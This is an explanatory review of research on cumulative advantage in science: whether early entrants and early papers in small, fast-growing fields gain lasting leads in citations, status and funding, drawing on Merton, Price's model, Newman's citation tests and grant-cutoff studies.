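# Cumulative advantage for early entrants to small, fast-growing research fields

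## What cumulative advantage means and who counts as an early entrant

Cumulative advantage means that the more one has of something, such as citations, money or reputation, the faster one gains more of it. Sociologists of science took up the idea in the 1960s to explain why a small minority of researchers gets most of the recognition. Many people believe that those who join a research field while it is small end up as its most cited and most senior members, and cumulative advantage is one possible explanation. Places to look for this pattern include early computer science, early bioinformatics, and AI safety, the research and policy work meant to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems.

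Suppose two researchers of equal ability, Anna and Ben, join the same field ten years apart. The field has 20 people when Anna arrives and several hundred when Ben does. There are decent reasons to expect Anna to do better. Her papers are among the few that anyone can cite, her name is one of a handful that newcomers learn, and she already has a record when universities start to hire in the field. But Ben has tested methods, more readers, and grant programmes that did not exist when Anna started. Anna also ran the risk, which Ben did not, that the field would stay small. Which of them does better depends on how early entry affects a career.

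### Merton and the forty-first chair

*The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968), by the sociologist Robert K. Merton, is the best-known account of how equal work can earn unequal credit. Merton drew on Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with Nobel laureates, who repeatedly told her that famous scientists get too much credit and unknown ones too little for comparable contributions. He named this the Matthew effect, after the line in the Gospel of Matthew about giving to those who already have. In *The Matthew Effect in Science, II* (1988), he repeated his 1973 admission that the original paper should have carried both their names because he had used so much of Zuckerman's material.

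Showing that credit is unfair requires holding the quality of the work fixed. Merton came close to this by looking at papers written jointly by people of unequal fame and at discoveries that two scientists made independently. In an example of joint work from his later essay, the geneticists Richard Lewontin and J. L. Hubby published two papers back to back, one describing a method and one applying it, and swapped the order of their names. The paper with Lewontin's name first drew about 525 citations and the other about 310. Lewontin was better known than Hubby among the population geneticists who read the papers, and both men attributed the gap to the Matthew effect. They may well be right, though the difference in content could also explain some of it.

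Merton's evidence is mostly laureates' recollections. The laureates were testifying against their own interest, which makes them more believable than aggrieved outsiders, but their recollections don't show how large the effect is. Merton conceded that almost nothing was known about how often editors and referees favour famous names.

Merton also described what he called the phenomenon of the 41st chair. The French Academy seats only forty members, so it has always left out some people as good as those inside. Descartes, Pascal, Molière, Rousseau and Proust never got a seat. Merton blamed bad judgement for some of these omissions, but the fixed number of seats for most of them. The fortieth and forty-first candidates may be equally able, but they end up with very different status, meaning how highly others rate a person as distinct from the quality of that person's work. When a generation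 has more talented people, more of them are left out despite being as good as the members. The same should apply to prizes and keynote slots in a research field, which are also limited, and this favours people who compete while there are few candidates.

Merton suggested a "ratchet effect", in which scientists who reach a certain eminence rarely fall much below it, although newcomers may overtake them. The effect protects reputation but not rank, so a scientist could keep all her reputation and still drop from third in her field to fortieth.

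Azoulay, Stuart and Wang (2012), in *Matthew*, separate two effects of status that Merton had described together. First, status changes how people judge a piece of work, even though its quality stays the same. Second, status attracts money, strong students and a job at a well-equipped university, which make the next piece of work better. To isolate the effect on judgement, they counted citations to articles that Howard Hughes investigators had written before their appointment, because later resources could not have improved those articles.

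If Anna's lead comes from biased judgement, the field is giving her credit that Ben deserves. But if it comes from resources, her work really is better by the end, and a panel that awards her the next grant is judging quality correctly, even if she got the first one by luck. Merton's figures on universities show how hard it is to tell these causes apart from the outside. Six American universities trained 22 per cent of the country's PhDs in the physical and biological sciences, but 69 per cent of the PhDs who went on to win Nobel prizes. Better laboratories could explain the difference, but so could skill at admitting the best students.

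### Three claims and four outcomes

People who talk about the benefits of being early tend to run three claims together:

- Early papers in a field collect more citations than later papers of similar quality.
- Early people end up with more status and better posts.
- A lead, once somebody has it, widens.

The claims about papers and people both concern first-mover advantage, the extra citations or standing that come from being early, beyond what the quality of the work would earn. One claim can be true without the other, since an early paper may keep gathering citations long after its author has left for industry. Derek de Solla Price's citation model covers only papers. Cumulative advantage requires the early entrant's lead to widen over time, so a constant lead does not qualify.

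If Anna and Ben each gain 50 citations a year and Anna started ten years earlier, she has 1,000 citations when Ben has 500. Twenty years later they have 2,000 and 1,500. Anna is still 500 ahead, but she now has only a third more than Ben rather than double. In this case she has only a head start. If instead each gains 10 per cent a year on their existing total, starting from 1,000 and 500, then after ten years Anna has about 2,590 and Ben about 1,300. The gap has grown from 500 to roughly 1,300 through cumulative advantage, meaning that what each of them gains depends on what they already have. Anna still has twice Ben's total, so a researcher who compared only ratios would see no change.

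Researchers define cumulative advantage in different ways. Perc (2014), in *The Matthew effect in empirical data*, uses "Matthew effect" loosely for cumulative advantage and several related growth processes. Kurlychek and Johnson (2019), in *Cumulative Disadvantage in the American Criminal Justice System*, find two meanings in use and illustrate them with credit cards. In one, inequality grows over time, like a debt that compounds. In the other, differences between groups persist and add up across several areas of life, like owing money on many cards at once. Bask and Bask (2015), in *Cumulative (Dis)Advantage and the Matthew Effect in Life-Course Analysis*, reserve "cumulative advantage" for one person's own rising path and "Matthew effect" for paths that diverge between people. Lynn and Espy (2021), in *Cumulative advantage*, use the term in almost the opposite way, for differences in trajectory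 within a group and never for a single career. Bask and Bask also use their distinction to make a point more important than the terminology. Two people can both be gaining while the gap between them closes, so a rising citation count for Anna is not evidence that her lead is growing.

Merton's 1988 essay describes two studies of whether leads in science widen, and they disagree about citations. Paul Allison and John Stewart compared about two thousand American scientists of different career ages and found more inequality among the older ones, both in recent publications and in citations. But they used data from a single point in time and assumed that the older scientists showed what the younger ones would become. Allison and two other colleagues later followed cohorts of chemists and biochemists, each made up of people who entered in the same period. Inequality in publications grew as the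 cohorts aged, but inequality in citations did not. Merton called this result "as yet" inexplicable.

Newer data show that concentration can persist for decades, but not that it grows. Kwiek and Roszka (2026), in *Top performers and top journals*, studied 144,314 Polish scientists over thirty years and found that the most productive tenth dominated access to leading journals in every period and discipline. They had earlier estimated that this tenth produced about half of national output, a share that stayed the same across three decades. The share could have held steady whether the same scientists stayed on top throughout or were all replaced.

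The chemists' result is a warning against measuring success by a single number. Four outcomes need separate treatment: citations, reputation, funding and leadership posts.

Citations attach to papers, and their total never goes down, but new ones can stop coming through what Merton called "obliteration by incorporation", when an idea becomes so standard that people use it without naming its source. This could easily happen to someone who laid a field's foundations. Reputation belongs to the person and, if the ratchet holds, outlasts the work behind it. Funding runs out unless somebody decides to renew it. A leadership post usually goes to one person at a time, requires a vacancy or a new institution, and often leaves its holder less time for research. Zuckerman and Merton proposed that the most productive scientists tend to stay in research while those whose output is falling move into other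 roles, such as administration, and Allison and Stewart's data supported them. If that holds generally, a field's leaders may not be its most cited researchers.

### Who counts, and who gets forgotten

An early entrant is someone who began working in a field before its main period of growth. The cut-off therefore differs between fields, and where people arrived in several waves, as in AI safety, moving it by a few years can change who counts. The definition must not depend on who later succeeded. "Early entrant" is easily confused with "founder", a word people seldom use for someone who tried for three years and quit.

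Suppose a field has 20 early entrants, and thirty years later 5 are famous and 15 are forgotten. A historian who interviews the field's pioneers will meet the 5 and conclude that early entry leads to fame, although it did so for only one in four. This is survivorship bias, which here means judging early entry only by the early entrants who stayed and became known.

Finding the other 15 is not enough, because one in four means little without a comparison. Suppose 200 people join later and 26 of them become famous, which is 13 per cent. Early entry now seems to have nearly doubled the odds. But suppose also that an exceptionally able person has a 40 per cent chance of fame and anyone else 10 per cent, whenever they join. If half of the 20 early entrants were exceptional, one would expect 4 famous people from that half and 1 from the rest, which makes 5. If only 20 of the 200 later entrants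 were exceptional, one would expect 8 plus 18, which makes 26. Those are exactly the observed numbers, and joining early did nothing for anybody. The whole difference is a selection effect: it comes from who joined. (Selection could also run the other way, if an obscure field mostly attracts people who could not get a place in an established one.)

Survivorship bias affected business studies of "market pioneers", which had found that the first firm in a market tends to keep a large share of it. Golder and Tellis (1993), in *Pioneer Advantage*, checked the historical record and found that nearly half of the true pioneers had failed and were missing from researchers' samples, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *How first mover advantage once unquestioned lost its grip on entrepreneurs*. Merton observed the same problem in the study of scientists, where late bloomers who gave up before anyone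 noticed them are unknown to us and we see only those who eventually succeeded.

Gelastopoulos, Sage and van de Rijt (2023), in *Inferring Cumulative Advantage from Longitudinal Records*, prove that even complete career records cannot by themselves separate talent from cumulative advantage. Their simplest case uses an urn that starts with one black ball and one red. Someone repeatedly draws a ball and puts it back with another of the same colour. Black stands for a success, so each success makes the next more likely, and talent plays no part. The chance that the first two draws are both successes is 1/2 × 2/3, or 1/3. In the second case, each researcher has a fixed talent p, which is their chance of success on every paper, and past success has no effect. If talent is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the chance that a randomly chosen researcher succeeds on their first two papers is the average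 of p², which is also 1/3. The two processes give the same probability for every sequence of successes and failures, however long, so no statistical test of these records can tell them apart.

The general theorems show that every model based on talent has an equivalent based on past success, and that the reverse also holds if the effect of talent may change over time. To demonstrate this, Gelastopoulos and colleagues fitted an urn model, in which success breeds success, to data from an online experiment with 48 unfamiliar songs. The model fitted very well even though they used the condition in which listeners could not see what others had downloaded, so a song's earlier downloads could not lead to more.

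The gap between Anna and Ben therefore can't prove either cumulative advantage or talent, whether it widens or stays steady. The theorems do allow the hidden "talent" to be almost any variable, including ones nobody would call talent, so in a given case one explanation may be much more natural than the other. But stronger evidence has to come from outside the career record. It can come from experiments or from regression discontinuity, which compares people just above and just below the cut-off for a prize or grant, who are nearly alike except that some of them won.

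### Why small, fast-growing fields

Early entry should matter most, if it matters at all, in fields that start tiny and then grow quickly. These fields have few researchers at first, so a competent person can become the authority on a topic by being the only one working on it.

Standards of quality are also unsettled. Azoulay and colleagues point out that theories of status need some uncertainty about quality, because people rely on reputation when they can't judge the work directly. In their own data, the boost from an appointment was larger for articles in novel areas of science. Growth then adds many more papers, and Merton expected readers to cope by looking for familiar names. He cited a survey in which psychologists chose between 15 and 23 per cent of the articles they read because of who had written them. In a field that has just multiplied in size, the familiar names mostly belong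 to people who were there before it grew.

Growth also creates posts, so newcomers can rise without anyone senior leaving, at least while funding lasts. Isaac Barrow, the first Lucasian Professor of Mathematics at Cambridge, gave up his chair at thirty-nine to his student Isaac Newton, who was twenty-seven. Merton remarked that in a period of academic expansion, Barrow would have stayed on and Newton would have received a new chair. Merton added that no single institution can expand like that forever.

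## How the first papers in a field collect citations

Researchers find much of what they cite in the reference lists of other papers, so a paper with many citations is easier to come across and cite again. In 1976 Derek de Solla Price, a physicist turned historian of science, built a small mathematical model on this idea. In the model, a paper's content has no effect on its citations, yet the earliest papers in a field gain an enormous lead.

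### Price's model

Papers join the field one at a time, and each cites m earlier papers on average. The chance that a new paper cites a particular earlier one is proportional to k + r, where k is the number of citations the earlier paper already has and r is a positive constant. Network researchers call this rule preferential attachment. Without the constant, a paper with no citations could never get its first. Price used r = 1, which makes a paper with nine citations ten times as likely to get the next one as a paper with none, and eleven times as likely once it has ten citations.

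Newman (2008), in *The first-mover advantage in scientific publication*, worked out how many citations a paper should expect given its place in the order of publication. A rough derivation takes only a few lines. When the field has n papers, they have about m citations each on average, so their values of k + r add up to n(m + r). A new paper gives out m citations, and an earlier paper with k citations can expect m(k + r) / (n(m + r)) of them. It follows that k + r grows in proportion to n raised to the power m/(m + r), starting from r on the day the paper appears. If the paper was the i-th of n, and t stands for i/n, its expected number of citations is

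γ(t) = r(t^(−1/(α−1)) − 1), where α = 2 + r/m.

The exponent 1/(α−1) equals m/(m + r), the share of citations distributed in proportion to existing counts. The rest fall on papers at random. The variable t measures publication order rather than calendar time, so t = 0.1 is the point at which a tenth of the field's papers had appeared, whether that took one year or ten.

For papers on the theory of networks, Newman estimated α = 2.28 and r = 6.38, which makes the exponent about 0.78. A paper 1 per cent of the way through the sequence should then have about 227 citations, a paper 10 per cent of the way through 32, and a paper at the halfway point 4.6.

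Some of this lead would exist without preferential attachment, because older papers have been available to cite for longer. If new papers cited earlier ones at random, the expected count would be m × ln(1/t). With m still at about 23, the same three papers would have 105, 52 and 16 citations. Preferential attachment more than doubles the count of the earliest paper but lowers the other two. With Newman's values, only about the first 4 per cent of papers get more citations than they would under random citing, which is fewer than 100 papers in a field of 2,400.

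The model produces cumulative advantage because the ratio between two papers' values of k + r stays the same on average, so the gap between them widens as the field grows. With only a head start, as when Anna and Ben each gain 50 citations a year, the gap stays constant. An early paper keeps gaining citations, although its share of the field's total slowly falls.

### Testing the model on real fields

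Network theory suited Newman's test because physicists had published almost nothing on it before the late 1990s. He took five well-known early papers and added the papers in physics and related areas that cited at least one of them, excluding review articles. That gave him 2,407 papers from June 1998 to June 2008. He estimated α and r from the overall distribution of citation counts alone, so he had no parameters left to adjust when he compared the formula with the order of publication, which makes the agreement more impressive.

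The table compares the averages he observed with those that his formula and random citing would give for the same groups of papers.

| Papers in order of publication | Price's model | Random citing | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First tenth | about 123 | about 75 | 101 |
| Second tenth | about 22 | about 44 | 26 |
| Last tenth | about 0.3 | about 1.2 | 0.08 |

Price's model fits the data much better than random citing does. The first tenth of papers has a slightly smaller lead than the formula implies, and Newman found more early papers with few citations than the model predicts. He hoped this was a sign that a paper's content affects how often it is cited. The newest papers received even fewer citations than the model predicts, probably because it takes months to read a paper, do some work and publish something that cites it.

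The data collection method favours the result, because any set of papers chosen for citing five famous early ones will contain some early papers with huge citation counts. Two of the five, by Watts and Strogatz (1998) and by Barabási and Albert (1999), had 2,623 and 2,579 citations, together about a fifth of all citations to the first tenth of papers. But the rest of the first tenth would still average about 80 citations each, three times the average for the second tenth.

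Newman also tested the model on papers about strange matter, a hypothetical form of matter that particle physicists had discussed since 1984. The data covered 24 years and again showed a first-mover advantage of about the predicted size. They also showed a bump in citations to papers from around 1999 to 2001, which Newman attributed to real developments in the physics.

The model did not fit the large literature that followed the discovery, in the early 1990s, that neural stem cells exist in adult animals. The oldest papers had more citations, but only in proportion to their age, so they gained citations at about the same rate as newer ones. Newman attributed this to the literature being part of a larger one on neural stem cells in general. The first papers on the adult cells therefore entered a field in which researchers already had plenty to cite.

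Newman's explanation is plausible, but he proposed it after seeing the result. Although he looked through the papers before reaching this view, nobody has a rule for deciding in advance which topics count as separate fields, so a supporter of the model could dismiss any failure by deciding that the field wasn't really new. If Newman is right, being first on a new topic inside a big established field brings no special advantage.

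### The very first paper

Price's model is a version of one that the economist Herbert Simon published in 1955. In Simon's model, a population grows by one item at a time. The new item starts its own group with a small probability ρ. Otherwise it joins the group of an existing item chosen at random. For citations, each group represents a paper, and the group's size represents the number of citations the paper has received.

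In *Simon's fundamental rich-get-richer model entails a dominant first-mover advantage*, Dodds, Dewhurst and colleagues (2018) noticed that Simon had overlooked the first group's advantage in his model. Every new item has to join the first group until a second one appears, which takes about 1/ρ steps on average. This makes the first group about 1/ρ times larger than expected from the pattern among the later groups, or about a hundred times larger if ρ is 0.01.

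A real example comes from Barabási and Albert's 1999 paper, which introduced the term "scale-free networks", and 692 later papers with that phrase in their titles. The decline in citations among the later papers implied that ρ was about 0.11. At that value, the first paper should have had about 9.5 times as many citations as the trend line suggested, and it had 9.78 times as many.

The agreement is weaker than it looks. The estimate of ρ was uncertain by 0.09 either way, so the prediction could have been anything from 5 to 50, and there is only one first paper to check it against. At least 94 per cent of that paper's nearly 12,000 citations also came from outside the 692 papers that the model was meant to describe.

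Dodds and colleagues also ran a thousand simulations to see how closely a group's final rank follows its order of arrival. The first group nearly always dominated. But from about the tenth arrival onwards, the middle 95 per cent of final ranks covered a hundredfold range. Luck matters less in Newman's version, because a larger r reduces the effect of the first few citations. In that version, the citation count of the paper expected to receive 227 citations has a standard deviation of about 90.

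### Are the early papers simply better?

Early papers might have more citations because they contain better ideas. They may also deserve credit for coming first, and Newman agreed that citing a paper for opening up a subject is usually quite proper. If so, their lead in citations is not evidence of unfairness.

Some late papers do far better than Price's model allows, so content must matter to some extent. Under the model, a paper from the middle of the sequence has practically no chance of reaching 60 citations. To find these exceptions, Newman measured how many standard deviations each paper's citation count was above the average for papers from around the same time. A 2006 paper by Ohtsuki and colleagues on the evolution of cooperation had only 63 citations, but that was 7.2 standard deviations above the average. Watts and Strogatz's paper, with 2,623 citations, was 7.1 above.

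Newman (2013), in *Prediction of highly cited papers*, revisited the fifty highest-scoring papers after five years. They had gained a median of 238 new citations, compared with about 16 in randomly drawn control groups. This fifteenfold difference probably overstates their advantage, because each control group had the same total number of citations as the fifty papers and so could consist of one or two very highly cited papers and many with hardly any citations. Growth rates are a fairer comparison. The typical high-scoring paper multiplied its citations by 5.24, and the typical control paper by 2.23. For the fifty papers with the most citations in 2008, the figure was only 2.48, so a late paper's citations can grow at a much faster rate than those of the most famous papers. The famous papers still gained more citations in absolute numbers, with a median of 376.

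*Ex-ante measure of patent quality reveals intrinsic fitness for citation-network growth* (2019) estimates each patent's quality from information available when the patent office granted it, before anyone could cite it. Accounting for quality lowered the exponent that measures preferential attachment by 20 to 30 per cent in the long run. A good part of the apparent advantage of already having citations is therefore due to better patents being cited more, though most of the effect remained. Whether the same fraction applies to scientific papers is unknown.

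Another possibility is that researchers cite the old classics out of habit, without using them. *The backbone of science* (Jeong, Marinelli and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to pick out the references in five fields that had supplied a key idea or method. In network science, the model kept about a fifth of the references. The most-cited papers were mostly the same as before, and citations were even more concentrated on them. If habit explained the classics' lead, they should have lost a larger share of their citations than other papers did. But the test is not very sensitive. Two similar prompts produced lists that overlapped by only about 30 per cent, and picking the same number of references at random gave nearly the same ranking. A founding paper may also supply a key idea because nobody had yet written anything else, so its influence doesn't show that it was better than later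 papers.

Being first is not enough to earn citations. In 1881 the astronomer Simon Newcomb pointed out that numbers in many kinds of data begin with low digits more often than high ones, but no field existed then to cite his paper. Frank Benford reported the same pattern in 1938, and it now bears his name. *On (Newcomb-)Benford's law* (2026) traces how Newcomb's paper fell behind Benford's in citations and remained behind. Newcomb's paper had appeared between two unimportant articles, and when it was rediscovered in a 1976 review, the law was named there after Benford alone. Prominent researchers then cited Benford carefully and Newcomb only occasionally.

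Experiments that assign popularity at random can show whether early attention itself attracts more attention. Chupilkin (2026), in *Social Influence and the Allocation of Scientific Attention in AI Populations*, ran such an experiment with AI readers. Copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol saw the titles and abstracts of all 114 regular research articles that the *American Economic Review* published in 2025, and chose which to read in full. The readers worked one after another in groups of ten, and could see how often earlier readers had chosen each paper. Later readers chose a paper 60 per cent of the time when it started with five invented selections, and 14 per cent of the time when it did not. The content was the same in both cases, so the early popularity must have caused the difference.

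These readers were language models picking a reading list, so the size of the effect may not carry over to human researchers choosing what to cite. In a companion experiment without the invented selections, Chupilkin found that showing readers earlier choices hardly changed the ranking of the papers but concentrated attention on the top ones. This suggests that popularity can exaggerate a shared judgement of quality as well as override it.

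### Growth after publication

Early papers in a growing field would have an advantage even if nobody paid attention to citation counts. Golosovsky (2019), in *Prediction of citation dynamics of individual papers*, starts from the fact that the age mix of reference lists in physics hardly changes from year to year. Papers from each of the previous two years receive about 8 to 10 per cent of references. Authors in a new field have very few recent papers to choose from.

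Suppose each paper has 30 references, three of them to papers in the same field from the previous year. If the field publishes 10 papers this year and 40 next year, next year's papers will cite this year's 120 times, or 12 times each on average. If the field had published 40 papers in both years, this year's papers would average only 3 citations each, even if they were just as good and as well known.

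Golosovsky calls this benefit timeliness and tested it on six topics in physics, including string theory, spin glasses and carbon nanotubes. Average citations in the three years after publication closely followed the predicted curve. The benefit depends on how fast the field grows just after a paper appears, so a paper published in the fifth year of a boom can gain as much from timeliness as one published in the first if the field is still growing at the same percentage rate. Among papers published in the same year, the spread in citations was about as large as the average, so many later papers did better than typical early ones.

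Sjögårde and Didegah (2021), in *The association between topic growth and citation impact of research publications*, found the same pattern beyond physics. They took papers from 2015 in more than 4,000 topics across eight disciplines and measured how much each topic's output grew over the next three years. They counted citations up to March 2021, controlling for the journal's impact factor, the number of authors and the number of references.

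Papers in faster-growing topics had more citations in all eight disciplines. In political science, the odds that a paper had more than three citations were 1.68 times as high in a topic that doubled its output as in one that stayed the same size. In psychology, they were 3 times as high. A paper that would otherwise have had an even chance would have a chance of about 63 per cent in political science and 75 per cent in psychology. The average topic grew by much less than this, between 10 and 60 per cent depending on the discipline.

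All these papers were published in the same year, so the study measures the benefit of topic growth, not of publishing first. Cause and effect may also run the other way, since a highly original paper can make its topic grow. Sjögårde and Didegah accept this for a few papers but doubt that it explains most of them, because a new topic also attracts early papers of ordinary quality. They say they don't know how the extra citations relate to quality.

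### Timing and the gender gap in physics

If earlier papers have an advantage, any group that entered a field late will have fewer citations, even if nobody discriminates against it. Kong, Martin-Gutierrez and Karimi (2021), in *First-mover advantage explains gender disparities in physics citations*, tested this on 541,448 papers from the journals of the American Physical Society. They looked for pairs of papers, one with a man as lead author and one with a woman, that shared far more references than chance would produce and so probably dealt with the same subject in a similar way.

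Across all pairs of a man's paper and a woman's paper, regardless of date, the men's papers had significantly more citations in five of the ten subfields of physics. Among pairs published within three years of each other, no subfield showed a significant difference. Women who published before their male counterparts gained about as much from being first as men who published before their female counterparts.

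Timing seems to explain much of the gap, but the title overstates its role, which is described only as an "influence" in the 2022 journal version. In nine of the ten subfields, the men's papers were still slightly ahead after matching, though none of the differences was significant individually. The men's lead was clearly larger among pairs from before 1995 than among later ones. The study also can't distinguish a first-mover advantage from the effect of age. A paper published ten years earlier has had ten more years to collect citations, and would be ahead even if both papers gained them at the same rate.

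In *Emergence of Structural Disparities in the Web of Scientific Citations*, Nettasinghe, Alipourfard and colleagues (2026) put more weight on whom authors choose to cite. Their model combines preferential attachment with the relative size of two groups and the tendency of each to cite its own members. When fitted to six disciplines, including physics, it implies that men favour citing men and that adding more women would not by itself close the citation gap. However, the model assumes that women make up a constant share of new authors. Most early authors in physics were men, so some of the apparent preference for citing men could be a preference for citing old papers. Kong and colleagues avoided this problem by matching papers by date, but their method leaves out women whose work was too unusual to have a match. In the model, a steady flow of new authors reduced the most extreme disparities,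 which is mildly encouraging for latecomers in general.

### Ageing, quality and the newer models

Price's model does not account for papers going out of date. A real paper usually gets most of its citations within several years, then is cited less as its results become outdated or too familiar to need a reference. Newman's network data covered only ten years, too short to show whether early papers keep their lead forever, as the model implies.

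The best-known correction to the simple model of cumulative advantage comes from Wang, Song and Barabási's *Quantifying Long-Term Scientific Impact* (2013). In their model, the rate at which a paper gains citations depends on how many it already has, its age, and its "fitness", a measure of how strongly it attracts citations apart from the other two factors. The rate eventually falls towards zero as the paper ages, so its total citations level off at a number that depends on its fitness. A late paper with high fitness can therefore overtake an early one.

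Researchers usually estimate a paper's fitness from its citations, so it may include the author's reputation or a fashionable topic as well as quality. Golosovsky deliberately counts timeliness as part of it. *Learning the mechanisms of network growth* (2024) also includes a proof that sufficiently unequal fitness produces the same long tail of highly cited papers without preferential attachment. Researchers therefore can't tell from the final distribution of citations which process produced it. Gelastopoulos and colleagues found the same difficulty in career records.

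Researchers disagree about how strong preferential attachment is. In Price's model, a paper with twice the citations gains new ones about twice as fast, leaving aside the constant the model adds to every paper's count. Golosovsky and Solomon (2013), in *The transition towards immortality*, found that the rate rises with the number of citations raised to a power of 1.2 to 1.3, so a paper with twice the citations gains new ones about 2.4 times as fast. *From Rapid Release to Reinforced Elite* (2025) reports a power below 1 for preprints, which are papers posted online before journal review. But preferential attachment alone would need a power of about 1.3 to produce the inequality seen in preprint citations, so something else must be adding to it.

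Some newer work tries to separate preferential citations from the rest. *Exploring the dynamics of external and self-citations* (2025) estimates the preferential share at close to 70 per cent, though that figure depends on the model used. The estimate is not far from the 78 per cent implied by Newman's figures for network theory. The paper also finds that self-citations follow a different pattern. *The Price-Pareto growth model of networks with community structure* (2025) extends Price's approach to literatures with several communities, which could help with cases like the neural stem cells. *An Agent-based Model of Citation Behavior* (2025) simulates authors who also weigh how recent a paper is and how close it is to their own topic.

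Search tools may contribute more to early papers' citation lead than researchers' attitudes do. *Leveraging LLM-based agents for social science research* (2025) describes a simulation in which language models act as researchers and cite papers from a list of recommendations. Replacing the recommendations with random ones weakened the rich-get-richer pattern more than hiding the citation counts did. If human researchers behave similarly, part of an early paper's lead comes from search engines that put highly cited work at the top.

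Lerner, Wittek and Heiberger (2026), in *Do Network Mechanisms in Science Vary Across Research Topics?*, estimated the strength of preferential attachment in 32 cancer research topics, using about 590,000 papers and allowing for other influences such as self-citation. It varied a good deal between topics and was stronger in older ones. Because they compared topics of different ages instead of following each one from its beginning, it is uncertain whether preferential attachment strengthens as a topic matures. If it does, the first papers in a young field may at first be cited mainly for lack of alternatives, and benefit from their fame only later.

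## How early recognition and funding bring more of both

Early entry gives someone lasting status only if success in one year raises their chances of success in the next, by bringing a grant, a better job or a name that reviewers recognise. The Nobel laureates whom Zuckerman interviewed were sure that recognition leads to more recognition in this way.

Comparing famous scientists with unknown ones can't show whether early recognition and funding themselves bring more of both, because the famous ones may also do better work. Matching scientists on their past records only partly solves this problem, because prize and grant committees try to pick people who are about to do well. If a committee has some skill at this, its winners will pull ahead of losers with identical records even if the award itself has no effect.

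Azoulay and colleagues describe a natural experiment that Timothy Simcoe and David Waguespack found in the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet. The phrase "et al." sometimes hid the name of a proposal's author, more or less at random. Hiding a high-status author's name reduced the chance of a download more than hiding a low-status author's did. The proposals hadn't changed, so readers must have been responding to the names.

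### Citations to work already in print

Azoulay and colleagues had no natural experiment to use, so they constructed a comparison group. They studied 424 American life scientists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large research charity, appointed as investigators between 1984 and 2003. An appointment brings a large budget for five years, usually with at least one renewal, and the right to add the institute's initials to one's affiliation. The comparison group was 2,375 scientists who had won early-career prizes in the same subfields but had not become Howard Hughes investigators.

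They began with the usual method, pairing investigators with prize winners of the same gender who had finished their degrees at about the same time and had published as many highly cited papers. They compared the papers that each pair wrote after the appointment. The investigators' papers collected about 10 more citations each, a premium of 12 per cent. When the paired papers also had to come from the same journal, the premium fell by more than a third. Better equipment and students could have produced the rest.

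To rule out that possibility, they turned to papers that the investigators had published before their appointment. They tried to match each one with a paper by a prize winner from the same journal and year, with a similar number of authors and the scientist in the same position on the author list. The two papers also had to have almost the same citation history up to the year before the appointment. They found matches for 3,636 of the 7,469 papers. If the citations of matched papers diverged afterwards, the most likely reason was that readers now thought more highly of the investigator.

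Citations to the twins hardly diverged overall. Papers that were at least two years old at the appointment gained no visible benefit. Papers from the year just before it gained about three extra citations in the first year and 24 over ten years, about a third more than their twins' average total of 68. Azoulay and colleagues call this effect relatively small but meaningful. It is a decent gain for identical work, but it went only to the newest papers, which made up 549 of the 3,636 pairs.

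Even this bonus may be an overestimate. A paper less than two years old has a short citation history, which makes its twin a less reliable match, and the newest papers may be the ones that persuaded the committee. Azoulay and colleagues checked whether committee members had made the extra citations themselves. They couldn't identify the members by name, but they knew that the institute recruited them from the National Academy of Sciences and from its own established investigators. These groups accounted for only a small part of the increase. The committee may still have been good at spotting papers about to take off.

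The effect also varies widely around the average. The table gives the estimated extra citations per year for papers published in the year before the appointment.

| Larger effect | Extra citations a year | Smaller effect | Extra citations a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less prestigious journal | 2.6 | More prestigious journal | 1.3 |
| Newer research topic | 2.3 | Older research topic | 0.8 |
| Draws mainly on other areas of science | 3.5 | Draws more on its own area | 0.9 |
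| Author with fewer past citations | 2.9 | Author with more past citations | 0.3 |

The estimates of 0.8 and 0.9 are too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Younger investigators also gained more than older ones. This pattern fits the theory that status matters most when quality is uncertain, and that another honour adds little for someone already well known.

In a young research field, topics are new and most members have short records, the two conditions that made the effect larger. An early prize or a well-known supporter could therefore count for more there than in an established part of biology. This is an extrapolation, since all the investigators studied were already distinguished and most worked in large fields such as cell biology and immunology. Azoulay and colleagues dropped three investigators in computational biology because the field was too small to supply a comparison group,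 so their method works least well in small fields, where early entry ought to matter most.

### What an early grant leads to

Azoulay and colleagues looked only at old papers, deliberately leaving out the other route to success, through the resources that status attracts. In *Productivity, prominence, and the effects of academic environment* (2019), Way, Morgan and colleagues examined that route through jobs. Using data on a whole research field, they compared matched pairs of academics to separate the effect of training at a prestigious university from that of working at one. They found that the workplace, rather than selection, drove productivity and prominence. They conclude that a good job locks in past success and makes further success more likely.

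Grants allow a sharper test because funders score applications and set a cutoff. The Dutch research council has awarded €2.4 billion since 2000 through a programme that is the main source of funding for young scientists in the Netherlands. The programme's first-stage grant, the Veni, gives €250,000 to people who have recently finished a PhD. In *The Matthew effect in science funding*, Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018) obtained the scores of both successful and unsuccessful applicants and used a regression discontinuity to compare those just above and just below the cutoff.

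Over the next eight years, applicants just above the line won more than twice as much further funding as those just below it, excluding the Veni itself. The gap averaged about €40,000 after four years and €180,000 after eight. Elsewhere in the ranking, applicants with neighbouring ranks did not differ significantly, which is good evidence that the grant caused the gap rather than a gradual change in ability. The best and worst applicants ended up about €450,000 apart, and the jump at the line accounted for 40 per cent of that.

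Part of the gap arose because the narrow losers were less likely to apply again. Of those just below the line, 40 per cent later applied for the programme's mid-career grant and 10 per cent won it. Of those just above, 59 per cent applied and 26 per cent won. The success rate among applicants was therefore 25 per cent for the narrow losers and 44 per cent for the narrow winners. If the losers had applied as often as the winners, and the extra applicants had also succeeded 25 per cent of the time, about 15 per cent of the losers would have won. The lower application rate would then explain about 5 of the 16 percentage points between the groups. Losers were no more likely than winners to have left academia or moved abroad, so departures don't account for their lower application rate.

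The other 11 points come from winners doing better when they did apply. The winners' research doesn't explain this, because Bol and colleagues found no jump at the line in publications, citations or the h-index, which combines the two. Reviewers may have treated the first grant as a sign of quality. They are often told to judge the applicant as well as the proposal, and past grants appear on a CV. The first grant may also have given winners time to write a better second proposal.

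The grant affected careers as well as budgets. Ten to sixteen years after the competition, 28 per cent of the narrow winners were full professors, compared with 19 per cent of the narrow losers. This is a large difference between groups that reviewers could barely tell apart.

The Dutch winners' lead grew, as cumulative advantage would predict, but some of that growth may reflect when large grants became available to researchers. Bol and colleagues counted four large grants, several of them for researchers well past their PhD, so there was less money for either group to win in the first few years. It is unknown whether the gap kept widening after the eighth year.

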